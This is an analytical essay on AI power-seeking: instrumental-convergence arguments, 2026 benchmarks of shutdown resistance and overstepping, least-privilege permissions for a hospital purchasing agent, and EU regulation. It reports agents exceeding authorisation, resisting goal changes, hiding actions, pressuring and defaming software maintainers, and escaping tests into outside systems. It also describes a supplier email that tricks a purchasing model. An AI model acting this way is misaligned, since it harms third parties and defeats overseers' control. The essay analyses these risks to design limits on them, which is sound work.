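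Defenders of the argument reply that an AI system might lack such values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Carlsmith had already accepted that advanced systems would probably understand what people want. He thought the difficulty was getting them to pursue it for its own sake. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood the unstated limits on its task, but weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had a deadline and access to real accounts.

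Thorstad also has several objections to the theorem, which he criticised earlier in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try.

Another objection concerns how the theorem counts options. Suppose engineers replace the robot's off switch with a standby mode that has nine states, which differ only slightly in how the robot counts sheep. Standby now leads to nine end states and the corridor to three, so nine goals in twelve favour standby. If real agents behaved like this, engineers could easily keep them harmless. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would more likely see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then we can infer little about the agent's choice from the number of end states, and the conclusion about shutdown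 relied on that number too. A defender could answer that people usually give AI systems goals about the outside world, so parking bays matter to those systems but ways of counting sheep don't. That is plausible, but the counting was supposed to make such assumptions about goals unnecessary.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a trained system by counting possible goals. He uses himself as an example: he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reassigning his values would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to become one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, and that some assignments are more likely than others. They still think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. We can't use the theorem to determine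 how hard this is, because it doesn't describe training.

Gallow grants that a system's desires are random and still finds only weak convergence. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Gallow's result differs from that of Turner and colleagues partly because Gallow allows the agent to care how an outcome comes about. For example, it might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize resources, even if the resources would later speed them up.

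With three or more acts, the agent is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to any of a hundred outcomes is worth roughly their average, which is less likely to be the best on offer than the value of a single certain outcome. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%, instead of a third each. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, but none towards survival or resources as such. Keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

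Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument casts doubt on the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms. It also matters for human control, because an agent with no reason to protect its goals has less reason to stop people from correcting them.

Tarsney defends a qualified version of the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and others too, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might for an agent with more money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at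 least a small risk to get it. Survival usually adds options, because a living agent can often produce the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

But most real choices open some options and close others, and then there may be no answer to which position is more powerful. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can veto one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can pick a favourite, which then has probability 3/5, while the others have 1/5 each. The table shows how much each position is worth to two agents.

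| | Can veto one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and two are worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent prefers the veto, and the other prefers to pick a favourite. Tarsney proves that, because preferences differ in this way, no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Dahl doubted that different people's power could be measured on a single scale, and the same problem arises here even with only one agent.

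The thesis is most useful for predicting how an agent will behave when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if one can bring about any outcome. It predicts much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals and pursuing power is risky. Outside limits on AI systems, if they hold, would therefore reduce both their chance of gaining power and their reason to seek it. Tarsney also warns that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about".

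### The argument on each theory of power

Resource-based theories support the argument most directly. Baldwin doubted that most resources work outside their own setting, but even he made an exception for money, time and information, and an AI system with almost any large project would want more of them. These theories give less reason to expect unlimited accumulation. Gallow points out that if a system only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

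On a relational theory, the argument also needs people to respond to what the system does. Suppose the corridor with three bays is open to the delivery robot only if a manager leaves it switched on. She will do so with probability 0.1, or with probability 0.7 if the robot asks her to, so Dahl's M is 0.6. Using the POWER values for shutdown and the corridor, the robot's expected POWER is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.525$$

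if it stays silent, and

$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

if it asks. The gain of 0.15 is M multiplied by the difference in POWER between the corridor and shutdown. If the manager ignored all such requests, M would be 0 and the robot would gain nothing by asking. The robot's power over her is what gives it more power to reach its goals, and training her to ignore it would remove both its influence and its reason to try.

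Carlsmith lists several ways a system might get people to act for it, including payment, promises, persuasion and threats. To disempower humanity, a system would need to have a large effect on very many people, some of whom would be using other AI systems to try to stop it. M was a little over 0.1 in the petition experiments, but nobody in them was defending anything against the AI. Carlsmith likewise thinks that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's capability, and doesn't consider success certain.

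Structural theories change the argument more, because under them people can lose control without any system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as gradual disempowerment, and deployment C is a small example. This version of the argument doesn't need Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, so Thorstad's and Gallow's objections about power-seeking don't affect it. Its conclusion can still be much the same. Carlsmith remarks that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human rules the world, and that what matters is whether humans have been left out in the same way.

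Carlsmith's argument covers only unintentional disempowerment, and he allows that people might one day choose to share power with AI. Structural loss can fall between the two. The hospitals chose to give the model more work and let the buyers go, but nobody decided to make the hospitals dependent on it. A system could also create this dependence on purpose, which Carlsmith counts as one way to seek power. An auditor who saw only that the buyers had left couldn't tell whether the model had recommended dismissing them to protect itself. The hospitals would be equally dependent in both cases, even if the model had passed every test for power-seeking.

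### Tests of whether current models seek power

Recent tests measure what models do when extra access or resources might help them. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) tested leading models as autonomous administrators of a realistic Linux system, looking for five kinds of behaviour that went beyond the task: preserving themselves, increasing their autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying their environment and concealing what they were doing. A language model judged the results, and Azarm and Wei used human labels to correct for its errors. This correction matters when the behaviour is rare, because a judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless runs would report power-seeking even in a model that never seeks power.

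The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. A 5% rate would still mean about 50 incidents in 1,000 similar jobs. The test detected power-seeking every time the instructions explicitly called for it, so it can at least detect obvious cases. Other failures were more pronounced, including resistance to changes in the model's goals. Azarm and Wei count that resistance separately from power-seeking, but goal preservation is on Bostrom's list, so the test found more evidence of instrumental convergence than the power-seeking rates alone suggest.

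*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether agents resist shutdown or acquire resources against their instructions. It varies eight conditions, including monitoring, permissions, the stakes, the clarity of the instructions and whether the agent can finish the task honestly. It also varies how useful the forbidden behaviour is. This matters because a model that takes extra access equally often when it has no use for it may just be careless. Models sometimes broke instructions for instrumental reasons, but relatively rarely and not necessarily because they were planning against people's interests. With 168 runs per model, such a test can easily miss very rare behaviour. A model that never misbehaved in 168 independent runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 1.8%, at 95% confidence.

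Low rates of observed power-seeking may also become harder to interpret as models improve. Carlsmith expected more capable systems to be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would notice and correct. Fewer visible attempts could then reflect either better values or better concealment.

Other tests examine what makes the behaviour more likely. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses 76 written scenarios in six categories, such as evading shutdown and copying itself. The researchers added a short ending to the prompt that either encouraged such behaviour or demanded transparency and compliance with human overrides. They then compared how often the behaviour appeared with each ending. If 38 of the 76 responses showed it with the first ending and 4 with the second, the gap would be about 45 percentage points. With a gap that large, one line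 in a deployment's instructions could greatly change how much power the same model seeks. However, the test also counts responses that only propose or endorse a strategy, which is easier than carrying it out.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies training, which Turner and colleagues' theorem leaves out. It compares versions of the model OLMo-3 saved during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of training on tasks whose answers a program can check. In one scenario, the model has to organise a climate conference for the greatest possible impact, and an AI judge scores the response from 0 to 1 for deception. A steady rise in such scores from one version to the next would be evidence that this kind of training makes models seek power, and would help to answer Thorstad's objection that goals don't arise at random.

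*PropensityBench* (2025) varies how much power an agent stands to gain, from authority over less than 5% of an organisation at the lowest level of pressure to over 99.9% at the highest. Access to the organisation's data grows similarly, from one team's data to nearly everything. If Tarsney is right, agents with many different goals should be much more likely to accept the larger offers, so a model that turns down a little extra access might still accept control of the whole organisation.

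## Limiting an AI system's power through its permissions

The hospital group can't yet learn from tests how its purchasing model would behave with control of the whole organisation, but it can decide never to give the model that control. The ceilings in deployment B, for example, prevent the model from spending most of the group's budget. Permissions limit a system's power without changing the model, as long as the system can't get around the people and software that enforce them.

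### Giving a program only what its task needs

Least privilege is the security rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) treats permission to read and permission to write separately. It also describes an early version of human approval called a "prescript", a rule that brings in human judgment before the computer allows access.

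Ordinary software often breaks the rule of least privilege. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire in *Paradigm Regained*. The game needs only to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and perhaps save one file. But on the operating systems they describe, it runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so it could also search her email and sell what it found. An AI agent is much better than Solitaire at searching email, and it has the same excess permissions if it logs in with an employee's password.

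In deployment B, the hospitals could combine several kinds of limit:

| Limit | Example | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The model can read stock records but not change them | Hiding a bad order by altering the records | Copying prices into a message |
| Expiring credentials | The key to the ordering system stops working every evening | Orders at night, or with a key stolen the day before | Ten bad orders before the evening |
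| Spending caps | 5,000 euros an order and 50,000 a day | A contract for scanners | Many small bad orders |
| A list of approved suppliers | The model can pay only companies on the list | Payment to an invented company | Favouring one approved supplier |
| Human approval | A buyer must approve the first order of any new product | A new product that a careful buyer would reject | Anything a buyer approves without reading |

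Guidance from Microsoft (2026) recommends separate roles for reading and making changes, and extra permissions that end when the job does. It also describes how permissions grow. A team gives an agent broad read access because the job seems to need only reading. When the agent is later expected to fix the problems it finds, the team adds write access without redesigning the role. Temporary access also becomes permanent in practice if it has no expiry date.

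Permissions that are harmless individually can also be risky together. Suppose the purchasing model is allowed to read every supplier's prices and to send messages to suppliers. It can then tell one supplier what another charges, even though an auditor who checked each permission separately might have approved both.

### Causing something without permission to do it

Miller and Shapiro imagine a computer user, Bob, who has no permission to read a certain file. Alice does have permission and sends him copies, so Bob can learn what the file contains for as long as Alice keeps helping him. Miller and Shapiro call this Bob's "authority", which corresponds to effective power and includes everything he can cause, directly or through others.

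The computer's settings show Bob's current permissions, but his effective power also depends on how Alice behaves. An auditor who knows nothing about her can still tell that Bob can't affect a file if no chain of permissions connects him to it. If there is a chain, the settings show only that he might be able to affect the file. In deployment A, the purchasing model is connected to the ordering system through the clerk, so it might be able to buy a scanner, and it can if she approves everything. Miller and Shapiro point out that "least privilege" could mean either the least permission or the least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

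A program can accidentally use its permissions to do something for a user that the user isn't permitted to do. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computing time. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file where it should write debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in the directory where it kept statistics, and Tymshare stored its billing records there too. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the notes, the compiler overwrote the billing records, which the customer could not have done directly.

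Hardy thought the code for writing the notes was originally correct. The problem was that the compiler held permissions from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not indicate which it was using. Tymshare's engineers let it switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to give programs tickets that both identify a file and grant access to it. (Computer scientists call such a ticket a "capability", which is unrelated to a model's skill.) Customers could then pass the compiler only tickets they already held, and they would hold none for the billing file.

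The purchasing model in deployment B could become a confused deputy if a supplier emailed it an offer and added that the hospitals had already agreed to buy 200 boxes. The supplier has no permission to place orders, but the model does. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with requests that the user had not authorised. On average, agents acted on 40.3% of the requests that came from a member of the user's family or household. The rates were similar for other senders, so the agents apparently took little account of who was asking.

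A language model receives its buyer's instructions and a supplier's email as text in the same input, so it cannot reliably keep the two apart. The hospitals can instead apply Hardy's remedy outside the model. When a buyer asks for dressings, the ordering software could issue a ticket for one purchase of dressings costing up to 2,000 euros. A misleading email might still lead the model to try to order something else, but the software would block the order. Bhushan (2026) similarly argues in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that permissions should narrow each time one program passes work to another.

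### Why a cap for each copy is not enough

A spending cap limits losses only until somebody notices the problem. If n copies of a model each have a daily cap of c euros, and the hospitals need d days to detect an error, the most they can lose directly is

$$L = n \times c \times d$$

In deployment B, one copy has a cap of 50,000 euros a day. If an error takes three days to detect, the hospitals can lose 150,000 euros. If they run 20 copies, each with its own daily cap of 50,000 euros, they can lose 3 million euros, so they also need a cap on the combined total.

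| Copies | Daily cap | Days to detect an error | Largest direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 euros | 3 | 150,000 euros |
| 20 | 50,000 euros each | 3 | 3 million euros |
| 20 | 50,000 euros each | 1 | 1 million euros |
| 20 | 200,000 euros in total | 3 | 600,000 euros |
| 20 | 200,000 euros in total | 1 | 200,000 euros |

Over a year, 20 copies with separate caps could spend 365 million euros, which is more than 90% of the group's purchasing budget. The hospitals would have moved most of the way from B to C without giving any copy a new permission.

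A shared cap can also block urgent purchases. One copy might spend the whole day's money on gloves by ten in the morning, leaving another unable to order insulin. The hospitals could reserve part of the total for urgent medicines or let a manager on duty release more money.

The software that enforces a spending cap should add up related orders. Otherwise, the model could split a purchase of 20,000 euros into four orders that are each within a cap of 5,000. The software should also count the full cost of a five-year contract, even if the first payment is small. A spending cap doesn't limit the harm caused when the model fails to place an order it should have placed.

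### How well limits held in 2026

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents stay within limits that a user sets in words. The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. They ran four models on the tasks, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something its user had not authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model and its setup.

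The test environment was designed to leave the forbidden actions possible. In one task, a user asked for a sales target that was in the agent's workspace, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. Restricting its read access to the workspace would have prevented this. The 19.2% therefore measures how often agents overstep when only instructions restrain them. It is a reason to enforce limits in software and isn't evidence that enforced limits fail.

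The figure is also a poor estimate of the rate in everyday work. All the tasks were based on cases that had gone wrong, which probably makes the rate higher than usual. But the researchers counted only actions they had listed in advance and limited each run to five minutes, so they may have missed other violations.

More capable agents were not reliably better at staying within limits. Across the 24 setups, the share of tasks that agents completed did not correlate with how often they overstepped. The overall rate of overstepping was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A new model's higher score on the purchasing test is therefore not a good reason for the hospitals to relax their limits, and neither is having only honest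 suppliers.

Telling agents the rules seems to help only a little. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arrange care on behalf of patients. In 76% of runs, the agents read a guide that explained when they needed consent. They still breached permissions in 29% of those runs, for example by scheduling care without the patient's agreement, compared with 39% of the runs in which they hadn't read the guide. Successful runs took 80 steps when agents broke a rule and 56 when they followed the rules, so the agents were not breaking rules just to save effort.

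In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet during a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

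AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they used it for something else without breaking out of their test environment. The access gave them more power than AISI had meant to grant. Under least privilege, they could have reached only the sites with the tools they needed.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some of the instructions wrongly suggested that an agent could not solve the challenge within its intended scope. AISI also couldn't tell how much the agents believed they were acting in the real world. But AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, and some behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly.

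The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise an alert until the 28th, about three days later. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and staff will have to justify internet access instead of giving it by default. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that agents had reached outside systems from within tests, as Bhushan notes.

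### Whether human approval works

One natural way to limit an agent that might misread its instructions is to have it ask a person first. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped their limits in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more often in tasks where they are already being careful. In addition, the user in the study was a program that rejected every proposal outside the agent's limits.

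People often approve actions that go beyond an AI agent's task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw prompts that asked them to approve an agent's actions. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task, or 40.3%. Participants who had first written their own permission rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, perhaps because they assumed that their rules had already blocked the dangerous ones. In an early sample of 94 people, user-written rules also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than ordinary approval did.

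Approval takes time, too. Reviewing 300 drafts a day at three minutes each would take the clerk in deployment A 15 hours, so she understandably stops reading them. If the hospitals let the model place small routine orders under a cap and sent her only the 30 most expensive or unusual drafts, her reviews would take an hour and a half. The model would have more permissions than before, but her approval would be a real check again because she would have time to read each draft.

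### What each theory of power recommends

On a resource-based theory, the hospitals should limit and inventory the resources the model holds. They first need to know how many agents they have, who created them, what the agents connect to and which data the agents can read, as Microsoft advises security managers. Many organisations lack some of this information. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

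Relational theories focus on the people the model affects. The clerk should be able to reject a draft easily and keep her own price list, and small suppliers should have the right to appeal to a human buyer.

These protections matter because an agent can harm people who refuse it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a case in which the maintainer of a software project rejected an autonomous coding agent's contribution because it was AI-generated. The agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Harsanyi would have counted the damage to the maintainer's reputation as a cost of refusing. Requiring approval before the agent published anything might have protected him, whereas a spending cap would not have.

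Under structural theories, the hospitals must also be able to do without the model. Microsoft recommends practising how to disable an agent, replace its credentials and reverse its actions. In deployment C, the hospitals would also need staff who practise buying, like those in the neighbouring group.

An auditor could check the caps in the account settings. She would have to talk to people and watch them work to find out whether the clerk feels able to refuse, or whether anyone still knows how to order insulin.

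### Two choices about deployment

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank would not let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts or take actions in them. Hong (2026) reported in Fortune's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that the bank blocks agents when it detects them using customers' login details, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through separate services. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that other large American banks are restricting agents.

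A customer who gives an agent her bank password gives it all her permissions, just as the Solitaire program gets all the permissions of the person who starts it. The agent may only need to read her balance, but it could also move her money. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents appeared to have exceeded customers' instructions, which Reuters could not immediately verify.

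Blocking agents from an account removes the risk, but also any useful work they might have done there. The German bank Scalable Capital chose narrower limits. Hong reports that its customers can use AI assistants to analyse investments and place trades, but they must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. Customers could still lose money on a bad trade, but an assistant can't send their money to a stranger, so the bank has prevented one of the worst outcomes while keeping much of the service.

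Microsoft announced in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) that it is developing controls that change an agent's permissions during a task. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026), an agent's permissions would last only as long as its assignment and would never exceed those of the employee responsible for it. The system would keep reassessing the risk as the agent worked. If the risk rose, a company could limit the agent to reading data, require a person's approval, or stop the agent. In November, Microsoft (2026) also announced a preview that extends temporary permissions to AI agents.

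With such controls, the hospitals could restrict the model during the day without switching it off. If the model in deployment B suddenly wrote to 50 new suppliers, it could lose the right to place orders but continue to prepare drafts. But this works only if the software detects the danger in time. Limiting the model to the employee's own permissions may also leave it with a lot of power, for instance if the employee is a purchasing director who can sign contracts for millions.

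### The pressure to widen permissions

Narrow permissions make a system less useful. If a hospital group's purchasing model can't spend more than 5,000 euros on an order, it needs a human buyer's help to order any scanner. If its access key expires in the evening, it can't respond to a shortage at night. The hospitals notice these problems every week, while the accident that a limit would prevent may never happen. Managers therefore have a reason to relax the limits, especially when a rival hospital group has already relaxed its own.

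In the survey that Zorz describes, 70% of respondents said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Most thought that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only about a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells security software, said that organisations don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". His company benefits from such worries, but his account matches Microsoft's description of how permissions grow.

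Wider permissions are sometimes the right choice. If the model has saved money for a year and buyers spend half their time approving orders they never reject, the cap is probably too low. But a good record is only limited evidence, because it mostly covers ordinary days, and Knight's faulty code had also caused no problems before the morning it started trading.

The hospitals can also widen the system's permissions if they improve their monitoring. If they learn to detect errors within one day instead of three, they can raise the daily cap from 50,000 to 150,000 euros without increasing the largest direct loss. They would have to test the monitoring first, for example by placing fake bad orders and timing how long the staff take to find them.

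## Laws and company rules that target capability, reach or permitted actions

A hospital group can set a spending cap for its own purchasing model because it knows where the model works and what it buys. A government writes rules for thousands of systems that its officials will never see, so it needs some criterion for choosing which ones to regulate. Existing rules are mostly based on what a model can do, how many people and businesses use it, or what a particular deployment lets it do.

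### Thresholds for capability

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Because capability is hard to test, regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

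Engineers estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The developer can do this calculation before training starts and before anyone has decided whether the model will draft orders for a clerk or run the purchasing of 40 hospitals.

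The threshold applies early, but it is crude. Recital 111 of the Act, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, but the 10²⁵ threshold stays the same unless the Commission changes it, so more developers pass it. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for these models expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have the extra duties, and warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the leaders. A relative standard has a different drawback. A model could in principle drop below it because its rivals improved, even if it remained just as good at breaking into computers.

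Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are company policies that call for stronger safeguards as models improve. All three have thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025; updated May 2026), a legal commentary, quotes their thresholds for AI that does AI research. Anthropic's was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. OpenAI's was the ability "to accelerate AI research", including by increasing a system's own capability. Google DeepMind's concerned AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

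Anthropic's and OpenAI's wordings describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind's wording refers to an actual rate of progress, which also depends on how much computing and access the company gives its models. Two companies with equally capable models could reach different answers under that wording. Each company decides whether its own model has reached the threshold, and it can rewrite its policy.

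### Counting users

The Act also lets the Commission add a model to the systemic-risk class if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the leading models. The criteria the Commission must consider, listed in Annex XIII, include the size of the model's training data, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered end-users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

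This list comes closer to measuring power than a training threshold does. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be "decisive" in its decision to designate a model. But reach may not be enough on its own, because Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If 10,000 companies came to depend on a mediocre model, the Commission could cite its reach, and the developer could reply that the risk had nothing to do with high-impact capabilities.

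User numbers are also a poor measure of dependence. If the 200 hospital groups that together buy most of a country's gloves used a model, they would count as 200 business users, or 2% of the threshold of 10,000 in Annex XIII. Ten thousand hairdressers who use a model to write advertisements would meet that threshold, although they could immediately go back to writing their own. The annex's criteria do not include how long users would need to replace the model.

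### Uses and permitted actions

Another part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their use for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and law enforcement. Providers of these systems must keep logs and make human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these obligations will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

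Buying gloves and insulin is probably not on the list, so the hospitals could move from deployment A to deployment C without triggering any of these obligations. If a small clinic used the same model to sort job applications, the obligations would probably apply. That makes sense if the main concern is unfair treatment of individuals, but the list leaves out a system that is powerful because it controls a large budget and no one could take over its work.

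Singapore's voluntary guidance directly addresses what an AI agent may do. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to "assess and bound the risks upfront" by choosing suitable uses and limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

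The EU has no separate category for agents. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argued in Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) that existing law covers them because it is technology-neutral. The law's definitions do cover agents, but an agent that can only read stock records may still have the same obligations as one that can spend millions.

Applied to the hospitals' model, the four kinds of trigger give these results:

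| Trigger | Test | Does it treat deployments A and C differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | No, because the model is the same |
| Reach | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No, because the hospitals are users in both |
| Listed use | Recruitment, law enforcement and other sensitive areas | No, because purchasing is probably not on the list |
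| Permitted actions | Tools, permissions and points that need human approval | Yes, because nobody approves orders in C |

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* goes further than the Act in separating a model from its surroundings. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the law. The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), concerns only the most advanced models. The chapter's appendix lists a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its surroundings let it do) as separate sources of systemic risk.

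The capabilities include offensive hacking, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The propensities include lawlessness, unreliable performance and power-seeking. The affordances and related sources include access to tools and computing power, the level of human oversight, how the developer releases the model, the number of users and interactions with other AI systems. Under the code, a company therefore has to consider separately whether a model could break into a bank, whether it tends to try and whether it has a connection to the bank.

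Affordances cover much of what turns capability into power in the hospital example, but the developer has to assess them. It can count its customers and see which tools its product offers, but it can't see that the clerk in deployment A has stopped reading the drafts or that the buyers in deployment C have left. Only the hospitals can find this out, and they have no duties under this chapter.

### Published weights

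The case for rules triggered by capability is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work. If a hospital uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer can cancel its access, filter its requests or withdraw the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, each of them decides what their own copy may do. A careful hospital would follow a rule about permitted actions, but a criminal with the same file could ignore it. Developers and regulators can act on all the copies only before publication, when they can assess only what the model could do in the hands of whoever gets it.

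The Act partly reflects this. It exempts developers of free, open-source models from some documentation duties, unless their models pose systemic risk. The rules are still difficult to enforce once a model is published. Technology lawyer Barry Scannell told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that removing a model from the European market might not matter if people could still get it online.

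Capability triggers also have drawbacks. They impose the same duties on a developer whose customers only summarise letters as on one whose customers run power stations. They also miss simple programs with great power, such as those behind the Knight Capital losses and Robodebt. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into limits outside AI systems and less into controlling models. Their approach is better suited to a hosted model in an ordinary business, where the damage from a bad order depends on the spending cap and the clerk who handles it.

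Rules about deployments also have a gap, because a laboratory may use its most capable model for months before any customer does. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites a 2026 METR estimate that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. Before release, a model has no outside users to count and no customer to set its permissions, but it may have access to the company's code and computers.

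### The EU dispute over tests that reached other companies

This gap became a legal dispute in 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It then sent both companies formal requests for information about how they contain and test their models, because it reportedly found the documents they had voluntarily handed over insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

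The dispute is over whether the Act applies to such tests at all. Its *Article 2*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. It also exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. The reason, according to Recital 25, is to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

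The structure of the Act supports lawyers who read the exemption broadly. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel called the Act "product legislation" in an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). A law about products naturally starts to apply when a product goes on sale. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties for systemic-risk models begin at that moment, and that OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach as an internal research model that it never released.

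The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex reports that it remains unclear how this clause applies when a model escapes. Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world, but the clause was plainly written for planned trials, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents there.

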